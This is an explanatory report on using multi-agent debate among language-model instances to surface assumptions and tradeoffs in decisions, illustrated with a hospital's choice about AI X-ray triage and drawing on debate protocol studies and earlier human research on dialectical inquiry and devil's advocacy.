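# Multi-agent debate for surfacing assumptions and tradeoffs, and how to evaluate the synthesis

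## What does it mean to use debate to surface assumptions and tradeoffs?

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, argue about a question before the system gives its answer. When debate is used to help people make decisions, each copy argues for a different option, and a final step turns the exchange into one recommendation with reasons. The opposing arguments are meant to bring out assumptions and tradeoffs that a single line of reasoning would miss.

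A language model's recommendation can leave out assumptions and tradeoffs. Suppose a company offers a hospital an AI system that sorts each night's chest X-rays so that radiologists read the most worrying scans first. The hospital asks a language model whether to switch the system on now or only after a six-month trial. The model recommends switching it on now, because radiologists will read urgent scans sooner and patients will therefore get treatment sooner.

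That "therefore" rests on the assumption that a doctor is free at three in the morning to act on the radiologist's report. If none is, the patient waits just as long as before. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, ran a trial at five English hospital trusts in which an AI system moved suspicious X-rays up the queue on randomly chosen days. The median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34.1, but the median wait for a CT scan, the next step towards a diagnosis, was 53 days either way. The trial team's likely explanation is that reports did not speed up enough to change what happened next, perhaps because the hospitals had little spare capacity to arrange further tests. Family doctors had requested those X-rays, so the result does not directly apply to a hospital at night, but it shows that the link between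 faster reading and faster care needs an argument.

The recommendation also involves an unstated tradeoff. Switching the system on now gives some patients six months of earlier readings, while a trial lets the hospital find out how often the system sends a dangerous scan to the bottom of the queue before the whole night's work depends on it. NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the health service in England, recognises the same tension in its guidance on AI software for chest X-rays. It sees an unmet need for quicker reporting but warns that the software could lead to missed cancers or unnecessary CT scans.

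Facts and values like these are *considerations*. A consideration is any fact, assumption, value or consequence that bears on which option is better. An *assumption* is a claim that a recommendation depends on without giving an argument for it. A *tradeoff* occurs when an option gains on one thing that matters and loses on another.

### The parts of a debate, and what to compare it with

An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and context (the text it works from). A *debater* is an instance instructed to argue for an assigned side or answer. A *judge* is a person or model that picks a winner or grades the output. The *synthesis* is the final text that combines the arguments into a recommendation with reasons, and the *synthesiser* is the instance that writes it.

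Published systems often merge these last two jobs. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies and finds designs in which one instance both summarises the debate and rules on it. The difference matters for decisions because a judge can stop after ruling for the six-month trial, whereas a synthesis should still state what the hospital gives up by waiting.

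Whether a debate adds anything depends on the alternative. The simplest alternative is a *single pass*, in which one instance reasons once to an answer, usually by working through the problem in writing first (a *chain of thought*). *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a more reliable method, which draws several chains of thought from the model and keeps the most common answer (a *majority vote*). The answers are *independent samples* because no instance sees another's work.

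A single pass also uses much less computing than a debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) points out in *PACE* that a debate among *K* instances over *T* rounds needs roughly *K* × *T* calls to the model, so a debate that beats a single pass may only show that more computing helps. An *equal-compute baseline* addresses this by giving a simpler method the same number of calls or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as the debate. For example, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compare debates of three instances over three rounds with a majority vote over nine independent samples.

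Both sides of that comparison make nine calls, but they do not use the same number of tokens, because debaters have to read one another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out the difference. Suppose each debater, from the second round on, rereads the question and the other debaters' latest messages. The debate then costs as many tokens as

*KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*

independent samples, where *r* is the length of a reply divided by the length of the question and reply together. With three debaters, three rounds and a question as long as a reply, that comes to 9 + 12 × ½, or 15 samples. A baseline of nine would give the debate a head start.

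Majority votes suit questions with short answers, but they suit the hospital's question badly because two instances might both favour a trial for different reasons, and a vote would record the verdict but not the reasons. For free-form text, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends instead comparing debate with a single call that reads several independent outputs and combines them. In the hospital's case, several instances would each write their advice alone and a synthesiser would merge it. If the merged advice contained the same assumptions and tradeoffs as the debate's synthesis, the arguing would have added nothing.

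### Three aims that share one name

Researchers do not agree on how to define multi-agent debate. Motger and colleagues note, for instance, that some definitions require the debaters to reach a common answer and others do not. Definitions differ partly because people want different things from a debate.

One aim of debate is to help a person supervise a model that knows more than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game for this purpose. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a judge who could not find the answer alone can still decide between the models by following the dispute down to a point simple enough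 to judge.

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from the theory of computation. With perfect debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes finding perfect play in board games of limited length. They intend debate mainly as a way to train models. Once trained, a model can answer without debating.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater proposes Alaska for a holiday and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues say explicitly that such a debate does not list every relevant argument. This one never mentions Bali's nicer beaches or the pleasant Alaskan summer.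 A well-played debate follows one line of argument to its end, and a debater who switches to another line loses. This helps a busy judge, but it is a defect for a traveller or a hospital board that wants to know all the relevant considerations.

Debate can also be used for a different aim, getting more accurate answers. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which instances of a language model debate without assigned sides. Each solves the problem alone, then repeatedly reads the others' solutions and revises its own, with the aim of reaching a single common answer. In one example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One instance first calculates a total of 225 gems, and the other calculates 595, which is correct. The first instance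 revises its total to 560, then accepts 595.

Liang and colleagues added deliberate opposition to debate in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023). They wanted to address what they called "degeneration of thought", in which a model that has become confident in an answer produces no new ideas when asked to reflect on it, even if the answer is wrong. In their method, one debater states a view, another disagrees with it, and a judge decides when the pair has reached a solution. One of their puzzles asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The answer is four rather than the tempting three because, as the opposing debater points out, the small circle also makes one turn by travelling around the large one.

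That puzzle comes close to what the hospital needs, because the opposing debater exposed a hidden assumption that only the distance rolled matters. But exposing that assumption also settled the question. Liang and colleagues told their debaters that "our objective is to find the correct answer", so any disagreement left at the end would have meant the work was unfinished.

The remaining aim is to expose the considerations in a decision that has no single right answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), which also separates oversight from answer generation, defines an open-ended question as one without a unique correct answer and distinguishes it from one that calls for free-form text. The hospital's question is open-ended in this sense, because two careful boards could agree on every fact and still choose differently if one cared more about patients who would benefit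 this winter and the other about avoiding a harm that the hospital itself introduced. A debate cannot remove that difference, but it might show each board what its choice depends on. Managers have assigned people to argue against a plan for much the same reason.

*PartnerMAS* (2025), a system for choosing business partners, includes a debate design of this kind. Its instances first assess the candidate firms separately. They then comment on one another's reasoning, but not the scores, to help surface "biases or overlooked factors", and may revise their own assessments. A supervising instance (a synthesiser, in this report's terms) resolves the conflicts and writes the final decision.

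A lively debate can feel informative even when it surfaces no new assumptions or tradeoffs. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models as legal advocates, notes that one advocate can outdo another either by raising a point the other missed or by making the same points more convincingly. Only a new point gives the judge more information. For example, if the debater who argues for switching on now only describes the rescued patients more vividly, the hospital learns nothing new.

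Two instances of one model given the same brief from the hospital have the same information, which is a good reason to doubt that they will raise new points in a debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when every instance starts from the same evidence, no amount of exchange can add information about the correct answer. But the theorem concerns an ideal reasoner that already draws everything it can from the evidence. Real models do not, and extra computation can improve their answers, so a debate could still bring out a consideration that the model was able to produce but had not. Degeneration of thought would explain why a single instance stops early. A simpler explanation would be that asking a model nine times produces more ideas than asking it once. Only an equal-compute baseline can distinguish these explanations.

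The rest of this report is about exposing considerations, which researchers have tested far less than the other two aims. Motger and colleagues found that most studies of debate use general-knowledge, mathematical or formal reasoning tasks, where correctness is easier to measure. Experiments on oversight also mostly score whether the judge reached the right verdict. This evidence is only indirectly relevant to the hospital's problem, because a debate might raise accuracy by correcting arithmetic without revealing any new considerations, or reveal several without changing the verdict.

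### Coverage, soundness and weighting

Without a correct answer to check against, an evaluator has to grade the reasoning in the synthesis. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, does this for dilemmas with more than one defensible conclusion. Experts in moral philosophy wrote the criteria for each dilemma. They cover whether the reasoning identifies the relevant considerations and underlying assumptions, whether it is clear and well supported, and how it brings competing considerations together. The same concerns lead to three tests for a decision like the hospital's.

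*Coverage* is the share of relevant considerations that a text includes. An evaluator scores it against a *reference list* of the considerations the text should contain. The hospital's synthesis fails on coverage if it leaves out the question of whether anyone on the night shift can act on an urgent report.

*Soundness* is whether each argument's premises are true and support its conclusion. The synthesis fails this criterion if it argues that the system will be accurate at this hospital because it was accurate at another with different X-ray machines and patients.

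*Weighting* is how much each consideration counts towards the recommendation. The synthesis fails on weighting if it mentions that a scan showing a dangerous condition could drop to the bottom of the queue but treats that risk as no more serious than the inconvenience of retraining staff.

A good result on one of these tests does not make up for a bad result on another. A synthesis could include every consideration on the reference list and get half the facts wrong, or consist entirely of sound arguments about cost and leave out the patients. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, similarly deny that moral reasoning is a matter of "enumerating as many considerations as possible". They divide it into finding the relevant facts, turning those facts into considerations, weighing the considerations, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. They include no separate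 step for checking whether the facts are true, which is reasonable for written dilemmas, where the writer decides the facts. A hospital can't assume the facts it is given are true, and debaters told to win may well offer it doubtful claims along with good ones.

Weighting differs from the other two tests because more evidence may not settle it. The hospital can find out whether a doctor is free at night and whether the system works on its own machines, but how many delayed readings it should accept to avoid one missed emergency depends partly on what it values. A good synthesis lists the weights it uses, so that the board can see which one the recommendation depends on and change it if they disagree.

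## How does a system get from opposing sides to a synthesis?

A debate system follows a schedule that sets which model instance writes next, what it reads before writing, and what the last step must produce. The schedule below goes from the hospital's question to a synthesis in eleven model calls. Most of its steps come from published systems.

```
BRIEF = the hospital's question and every fact the hospital supplies
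A, B  = two debaters
S     = the synthesiser

1. OPENINGS (2 calls)
   A and B each read:  BRIEF
   Each writes:        considerations for every option, including
                       options that BRIEF leaves out

2. SIDES (no calls)
   A coin toss gives one debater "switch on now"
   and the other "trial first"

3. CASES (2 calls)
   Each debater reads: BRIEF, its own opening, its side
   Each writes:        the best case for its side

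4. REBUTTALS (2 rounds x 2 debaters = 4 calls)
   Each debater reads: BRIEF, its own messages so far,
                       the other debater's latest message
   Each writes:        replies, and any point it concedes

5. ASSUMPTIONS (2 calls)
   Each debater reads: BRIEF, all messages from steps 3 and 4
   Each writes:        what its own case needs to be true but
                       never argued for, and what would overturn it

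6. SYNTHESIS (1 call)
   S reads:            BRIEF, everything from steps 1 to 5
   S writes:           a recommendation, considerations for each
                       option, assumptions with what would overturn
                       them, unresolved disagreements

TOTAL: 2 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 11 calls
```

The schedule needs *K*(*R* + 3) + 1 calls for *K* debaters and *R* rounds of rebuttal. With two rounds, that is 11 calls for two debaters and 16 for three. A baseline with 11 calls would have ten instances write their advice independently and an eleventh merge it.

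Suppose one debater argues for switching the system on now because radiologists will reach urgent scans sooner. The other, arguing for a trial, replies that an earlier report helps only if a doctor is free to act on it. The first concedes this for the small hours, but adds that the morning team would have the urgent reports ready when it arrives. In step 5, the debater for the trial has to list the assumptions behind its own case. One is that six months will bring enough dangerous scans to measure how often the system misplaces them. The value of a trial depends on this assumption, but the rebuttals didn't mention it.

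### Why the steps come in this order

The instances write their openings before the discussion because models tend to build on whatever they have just read. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) noticed that later speakers often improved the first speaker's answer instead of proposing their own. When the researchers had all three instances draft an answer alone before talking, accuracy on a set of multi-step reasoning questions rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. If instances speak in turn without such a step, only the first message is independent, because every later message responds to earlier ones, as *When Order Matters* (2026) points out.

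Assigning sides after the openings preserves a record of what each instance wrote before it had a side to defend. An instance arguing for switching on now has no reason to raise the risk of a misplaced scan, but it may have listed that risk in its opening. Assigning sides by coin toss keeps the debaters' first views from determining which side they argue.

During the rebuttals, a debater can concede just to reach agreement. *DiscernBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle requests in institutional settings, includes instructions meant to prevent this. When three specialist instances make conflicting recommendations, they reconsider their judgments, but each may revise only if another's reason reveals a concrete fact about the case. The instructions add that "Disagreement itself is not evidence." Debaters with assigned sides need a variant of this rule, under which they concede any point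 the other side has shown to be true but keep arguing for their option.

Asking instances to state their assumptions probably does more to bring them out than having the instances argue. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) compared simpler methods with a system in which four instances move through set stages, from private proposals to a written decision. Across 45 tasks, such as software design and policy analysis, the staged system stated an average of 3.6 assumptions per task, while four instances debating freely stated 0.2. A single instance told to reason carefully and follow a structured format stated 3.3, nearly as many as the staged system. These counts don't measure whether the assumptions were important.

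The synthesiser must keep every distinct point and also choose between the options, and these two jobs conflict. *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026), which follows individual claims through exchanges between models, includes a prompt for only the first job. The prompt draws on the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and read a summary of the group's answers between rounds. It tells a moderator to preserve every distinct item, merge only near-duplicates and not "evaluate, rank, endorse, balance, or seek consensus". The hospital could have a separate instance compile this list and give the synthesiser both the list and the debate. That would add a twelfth call, and if the synthesiser read only the list, the handover would be another point where facts could be lost.

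### The choices behind a design

The hospital's schedule is one of many possible designs. Motger and colleagues sort the design choices by who takes part, how they interact and how they reach agreement. The 141 studies they cover, all found by July 2025, contain 151 distinct designs. In the table, a design that tries several options counts under each of them.

| Choice | What the reviewed designs do | The hospital's schedule |
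|---|---|---|
| Model behind the debaters | Same model 81.5%, different models 27.8% | Same model |
| Personas (background, personality or stance) | Different 53.6%, shared 44.4% | Opposing stances |
| Roles besides debater | Judge 38.4%, summariser 21.9%, moderator 17.2%, fact-checker 6.0% | Synthesiser |
| Who sees whom | Everyone sees everyone 72.2%, a restricted network 23.2%, separate groups 3.3% | Debaters see each other from step 4 |
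| Order of speaking | Simultaneous 47.0%, in turn 42.4%, a mixture 8.0% | Simultaneous |
| What they pass on | Full messages 86.1%, summaries 10.6% | Full messages |
| Who decides | The group 52.3%, a judge 39.1%, a combination 4.0% | Synthesiser recommends, board decides |
| How they decide (97 designs that specify it) | Majority vote 46.4%, consensus 20.6%, evaluating the arguments 13.4%, scoring 10.3% | Evaluating the arguments |

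The hospital needs a judge to evaluate the arguments themselves, but only about one in eight of the designs that specify a method works this way (last row).

Using the same model for every debater is cheap and makes experiments easier to interpret, but the debaters then share their blind spots. Different models might raise different considerations, but Motger and colleagues warn that a better result may then come from a stronger model in the group rather than from the debate. Assigning personas is a weaker way to get variety. One study in the review found that personas alone may not produce different reasoning, so it also gave each instance a different reasoning strategy. Assigning opposing stances is more dependable because it forces counterarguments, though it can also create a conflict where the question has none.

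The table leaves out whether debaters can consult outside sources, such as databases or medical guidelines. Only 6.0% of the designs allow this, and in 94.7% debaters work from the messages of the current debate. This choice affects the hospital directly, because a debater with access to the night rota can check whether a doctor is free at three in the morning instead of arguing about it.

A debate system reflects about a dozen such decisions, so two studies of "debate" may have tested very different things. Changing one decision at a time avoids this problem. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) does this with logic puzzles, starting from a baseline team of three and varying six factors separately, including team size, speaking order and whether debaters see one another's confidence.

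### Four designs and what each can expose

The assumptions and tradeoffs that come up depend largely on what the instances are told to look for. A debate without assigned sides, such as the method of Du and colleagues, exposes differences between the instances' first answers, including plain mistakes. But if every instance initially recommends the trial, nothing in the design leads any of them to question it.

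A critic's job is to find fault with one proposal. Given the advice to switch on now, it would probably notice that there may be no doctor free at night. It would have no reason to examine the trial, so it would not challenge the assumption that six months will bring enough dangerous scans. This design suits a hospital that has nearly decided and wants to know what could go wrong.

Having two advocates argue for rival options helps reveal tradeoffs, because one has to spell out what the hospital gains by acting now and the other what it risks. But both advocates accept the choice as given, so neither has a reason to suggest a third option, such as switching on now while a radiologist still checks the bottom of the queue every night. In the schedule above, such an option can come up in the openings, which the instances write before they have a side.

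In a panel, each instance has a different job and a synthesiser combines their work. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses two such panels to carry out machine-learning research and write it up. Before an experiment, an Innovator proposes risky hypotheses, a Pragmatist judges whether they fit the available time and hardware, and a Contrarian looks for weaknesses. A synthesiser turns their work into two to four testable hypotheses and notes what each must be compared with. After the experiment, an Optimist picks out strong findings, a Skeptic questions their statistical significance, and a Methodologist checks whether others could reproduce them. A synthesiser then separates the claims that the results support from those they do not.

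Liu and colleagues measured the panels' contribution by removing them. Across ten research topics, counting the best of three attempts for each, the average quality of the finished papers fell from 5.62 to 4.25 out of 10, and the number that reached the acceptance mark fell from three to one. This is the clearest sign that role panels can improve open-ended work. It does not show which part of the panels helps, because the researchers did not replace the missing calls. Three instances with identical instructions and a synthesiser might have done as well. The panels also did not catch every problem. In one run without human help, the system wrote a complete paper comparing eight methods that had all produced identical results.

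Prakash's results give some reason to doubt that the roles matter. The staged system assigns its four instances to define the problem, explore possibilities, challenge proposals and integrate the results. When Prakash gave all four the same generic instructions, the average grade was 8.61 out of 10, compared with 8.24 for the full system. However, the version without roles ran on fewer tasks. A panel for the hospital would also depend on somebody choosing the right roles, because the night-shift doctors' workload may never come up if nobody speaks for them.

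Commercial products offer parts of these designs. The closest match is an experimental, opt-in feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes instances that message one another directly and challenge one another's findings while a lead instance synthesises the results. In one sample request, the user asks for three teammates, "one playing devil's advocate". However, the opposition comes from the user's request, and the feature has no fixed sequence of cases and rebuttals.

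Microsoft offers a Model Council in early access, as part of the Researcher agent in its Copilot assistant. GPT and Claude models each write a full report on the same question, and a summary then shows where the reports agree, where they diverge and what each uniquely contributes. Microsoft describes no step in which the models answer each other, so the Council is closer to the baseline, in which a further call merges independent outputs, than to a debate. xAI has a model in which several agents discuss a query and a leader synthesises the discussion, but it presents this as collaboration. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a division of labour, in which a root agent splits a task among other agents and combines their work. A hospital that wanted opposing sides, rebuttals and a list of assumptions would have to write the instructions for them itself.

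### What changes when only the protocol changes

Some studies hold the models and questions fixed and vary the rules of the exchange. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) had three models estimate how 20 world events affected US inflation, in two rounds, with five repetitions per event. Under a within-round protocol, the models spoke in turn and read what the others had just written. Under a cross-round protocol, they read only the messages from the previous round. A rank-adaptive protocol added a judge model that ranked the three after the first round and silenced the lowest-ranked one in the second. In a control condition, no model saw another's work.

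The study measures agreement by how much the spread of the forecasts shrinks:

agreement = 1 − (variance in the last round ÷ variance in the first round)

Scores below zero count as zero. If the variance falls from 4 to 1, for example, the score is 0.75. The rank-adaptive protocol scored 0.29 higher than the cross-round protocol and 0.32 higher than the control. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because silencing one of three models leaves fewer forecasts that can differ. The models referred to one another most often under the within-round protocol, although its lead over the cross-round protocol was too small to rule out chance.

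The control produced the most varied arguments, with a diversity score 0.05 to 0.08 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) than that of any protocol with interaction. The score counts differences in vocabulary, so two models that raised the same objection in different words would look diverse. Still, the result supports collecting the openings before the debaters meet. Protocols that reward fast agreement may suit an economist who needs one forecast, but the result gives the hospital a reason to avoid them, because it wants to know why the models differ.

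Kaesberg and colleagues varied only how the debate ends, comparing four kinds of vote with three levels of consensus. With Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 percentage points on reasoning tests, and consensus beat voting by 2.8 points on knowledge tests. They argue that voting helps on reasoning tests because it preserves several lines of reasoning, while consensus helps on knowledge tests because it makes several instances of the model check the same fact.

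The larger of those figures should be treated with caution because it comes almost entirely from two of the three reasoning tests, and on one of them, a set of murder mysteries, the small model failed to follow its instructions under consensus. The larger Llama 3 70B did not have that problem, and its debates did not show the same large gain. They beat a single chain of thought in only a few cases.

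Two smaller findings from the same experiments matter more to the hospital. Groups required to reach consensus did so after an average of 1.42 rounds. When instances could approve as many answers as they liked, 59% of the debates ended without a decision, often because the instances approved everything. These models agreed too easily to be good at finding faults, and telling them to be critical made their answers more varied but not reliably more accurate.

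Longer debates did not help much either. Kaesberg and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly as they raised the number of rounds before a vote from one to ten. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies to Enhance Requirements Engineering with Large Language Models* (Oriol, Motger and colleagues, 2025) tested two advocates and a judge on 621 software requirements. One advocate argued that a requirement described what the program does, and the other that it described a quality such as speed. A single instance scored 0.726 on F1, a common accuracy measure. The judge scored 0.835 when the advocates did not read each other's arguments and 0.841 when they had one round of rebuttal, which roughly doubled the cost.

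Nearly all of the improvement therefore came before the debaters replied to each other. Some of it may not come from advocacy, because the single instance was prompted to classify a list of requirements, while the debaters took one at a time. A rebuttal could also reveal a consideration without changing the verdict, and these scores would not capture that. For the hospital, two rounds is a reasonable upper limit until somebody measures what a third adds.

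A fixed number of rounds is a crude stopping rule. *BoardroomAI* (2026), a decision system that a person can steer, gives every objection a status, such as open, answered or accepted as a remaining problem. Discussion can stop only when no objection is open and the system has met its other conditions, such as having enough evidence. If it cannot meet them, it returns the decision as unresolved.

The staged system in Prakash's experiment combines many of these devices, with mixed results. On the 40 tasks that were not routine, a model acting as judge scored it 0.95 points higher than free debate on a ten-point scale. But over all 45 tasks, a single instance scored higher than the staged system (8.84 against 8.24), named more risks (10.5 per task against 4.3) and used about 1/62 as many tokens. Structure appears to offset some of the harm from free debate, but not to make debate better than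 a careful single pass.

The staged system beat the single instance, 9.56 to 9.25, on one type of task, in which the answer depends on combining partial information from several perspectives. Five such tasks are only weak evidence, but the result fits Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's theorem that exchange adds no information when every instance starts from the same evidence. The hospital could apply this by giving one debater the night rota and the other the system's test results from elsewhere. For a fair comparison, the single-instance baseline would then need both documents.

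### What the synthesis should contain

Prakash and *BoardroomAI* both end with a structured document instead of a verdict. Each document gives the chosen option, the remaining objections, a minority report and the conditions for reopening the decision. *BoardroomAI* adds the alternatives, the assumptions and a statement of uncertainty. Four parts cover what the hospital board needs. The entries below are invented.

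| Part | What the hospital's synthesis might contain |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Run the six-month trial first. |
| Considerations for each option | Switching on now: radiologists read urgent scans sooner from the first night. Trial first: the hospital learns how often the system sends a dangerous scan to the bottom of the queue before it relies on the system. |
| Assumptions, with what would overturn them | Waiting costs patients little, because doctors are seldom free at night to act on a report. A rota showing that one usually is would overturn this. Six months will bring enough dangerous scans to measure the error rate. Past records showing very few would overturn this. |
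| Unresolved disagreements | Fact: whether the system's accuracy at other hospitals carries over to this one's machines. Value: how many delayed readings are worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency. |

Listing each assumption with the evidence that would overturn it shows the board what to check. Checking the rota might take an hour, and if it shows a doctor on hand most nights, the case for waiting is much weaker. From an assumption without such a test, such as "the system will perform well", the board learns only that something could be wrong.

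The document should include the considerations for the losing option even when the recommendation is firm. Otherwise, the board cannot tell whether the synthesiser forgot the benefit of earlier readings or considered it and found it outweighed.

Disagreements about facts and disagreements about values need separate entries because they call for different responses. The hospital can settle the question about its machines by testing the system on its own past scans, but the board has to decide the value question. *BoardroomAI* likewise lets only a person defer a required value judgment.

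Assigned sides make this last part of the synthesis harder to write. A debater told to argue for the trial will still argue for it at the end, however weak its case has become, so a remaining disagreement may reflect only those instructions. The disagreement is more likely to be real, and probably belongs in the document, if the two instances already differed in their openings, before either had a side, or if a debater conceded its other points but could still give a reason for this one.

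A required heading also encourages filler. Prakash's system produced a minority report in 98% of its runs, which shows that it follows its template but not whether there was a minority view worth reporting. *BoardroomAI* builds its minority reports only from objections that are still open or the system has accepted as remaining problems, and each must include the evidence and the condition under which it would change the recommendation. If an objection from the hospital's debate could not change the recommendation under any condition, it can go in the list of considerations instead.

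## What happened when human groups used assigned opposition?

Business planners assigned people to argue against plans decades before anyone assigned language models to do so. Mason (1969), in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, argued that a good planning technique should expose a plan's assumptions, so that managers can reconsider them, and should suggest better assumptions. Existing techniques often did neither, so Mason tried a new one at a company called RMK Abrasives.

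*An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992) describes a company whose top executives had split into two camps with rival plans and had no time to test the assumptions behind either. Mason showed that every one of the company's operating figures could support both plans. The executives were interpreting the figures differently, though they had thought they disagreed about the figures themselves. Mason then presented the two sides in a structured debate that stressed their assumptions, and the executives wrote a new plan.

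Similarly, the hospital's shortage of radiologists supports switching the X-ray system on now if the main danger is a long queue, but it supports a trial if the main danger is that nobody has time to notice a scan the system has wrongly put last.

### Two ways to oppose a plan

In Mason's technique, *dialectical inquiry*, one side presents a plan with its assumptions, the other builds a counterplan on the opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two before writing a final plan. In *devil's advocacy*, which is simpler, somebody attacks the plan but does not have to offer another.

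If the plan is to switch the system on now, a devil's advocate need only point out that there may be no doctor free at night. Under dialectical inquiry, someone has to assume that no doctor is free and work out what the hospital should do then. The answer might be to hire a night doctor first rather than run the six-month trial.

A debate between advocates for "switch on now" and "trial first" is therefore not dialectical inquiry, because neither advocate has to build a new option from reversed assumptions. The eleven-call schedule could add this step before the rebuttals, with each debater reversing the other's assumptions.

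Simko also describes a later version by Emshoff and Mitroff. Participants list the assumptions behind each strategy, negate them, and check whether the same data could support a strategy built on the negations. They then rate every assumption for importance and certainty. The hospital's synthesiser could use these ratings too, because the board should first check the assumptions that are important but uncertain.

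### Better decisions, but less acceptance

Dialectical inquiry did poorly in the first laboratory experiments. In one that Simko reviews, 108 business undergraduates managed a simulated shop. Students who received an expert's plan with a critique earned more than those who received a plan and a counterplan, the form used in dialectical inquiry. Cosier and Aplin (1980) gave a planning case to 32 planners from the charity United Way of America, and the reports written under dialectical inquiry were generally worse than the others. But participants in both experiments only read the opposing documents and did not debate them, and the United Way planners worked alone.

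Results improved when groups did the arguing themselves. Simko reports a 1986 experiment in which Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of MBA students analyse a business case. Some groups used dialectical inquiry, some used devil's advocacy, and some worked by consensus, discussing the case until they agreed, with no assigned opposition. Management researchers and teachers then graded the work. Both kinds of opposition led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry was more effective than devil's advocacy at bringing out assumptions.

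*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with middle managers, who used their method more than once. Assigned opposition again produced better decisions than consensus, but this time dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy did equally well. Managers in the opposition groups also reported rethinking their own assumptions more. Groups using any of the three methods made better and faster decisions with practice.

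These experiments resemble the hospital's problem more than most tests of debate between models do, because the graders assessed assumptions as well as conclusions. But a group could earn a high grade for the assumptions it stated and still miss a more important one.

A group might also do well simply because it contains one good analyst. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, checked this by comparing groups with their own members. Groups with assigned opposition produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, but consensus groups did not. According to Simko, the opposition groups also did better than their best member. This is a harder test, because a group can beat its average member just by deferring to its most able one.

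In the 1986 experiment, members of consensus groups accepted their group's decision more readily than members of groups with assigned opposition. They were also more satisfied and more eager to keep working together. The middle managers showed the same difference in acceptance. *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (Fjermestad, 2005) reports it for online groups too, although those using dialectical inquiry felt that they had examined the problem more deeply.

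*The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991), a small experiment, replaced the written case with a computerised business game. Both students and managers were more satisfied with assigned opposition than with consensus. Only two groups of managers used each method, so this is weak evidence against the earlier pattern. In later experiments, Simko tried to lower the tension by having each subgroup argue for the other's plan. These groups performed about as well as those using ordinary dialectical inquiry, but their members perceived much less conflict.

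Much of this problem disappears when instances of a model do the arguing, because they don't have to keep working together afterward. The hospital board still has to accept the decision, but it may react differently from the people who resisted in these experiments, because they took part in the argument and the board only reads it.

Researchers disputed for years whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, combined the existing results statistically to resolve the dispute and, according to Simko, found neither superior. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, write that past research had shown both to work better than using an expert's advice without any conflict.

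The choice between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy still depends on which studies one trusts. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies in the fifty years after Mason's. Case and field studies support dialectical inquiry, while experiments favour devil's advocacy. The field studies involved real managers with real problems, but Simko notes that they did not compare dialectical inquiry with other methods, so they cannot show that a simple critique would have done worse. Many of the experiments did compare the methods, but they reduced dialectical inquiry to having participants read two documents. A hospital board that reads a finished debate is in much the same position as those participants, which is a reason to let its members question the debaters.

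### Facts that only one member holds

Opposition can help more when people know different things. The psychologists Stasser and Titus studied a problem of this kind in 1985, called a *hidden profile*, in which each member of a group holds some facts that the others lack, and the best option becomes clear only when they pool their facts. In the invented example below, three people choose between two job candidates by counting each one's strengths.

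| | Strengths all three know about | Strengths only one person knows about | Strengths each person can count | Strengths the group knows in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1 | 6 (two per person) | 3 | 7 |
| Candidate B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

All three people prefer B before they meet, although A has nearly twice as many strengths. If they then discuss the information they all have, they will talk about B's four strengths and become more confident in the wrong choice. Real groups tend to do this because members repeat shared information more than they mention what only they know.

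A devil's advocate can interrupt the early agreement. A challenge to B gives each person a reason to mention the two private facts they know in A's favour. The challenge has to draw out those facts, because an argument based only on what everybody knows would leave B ahead by four to one.

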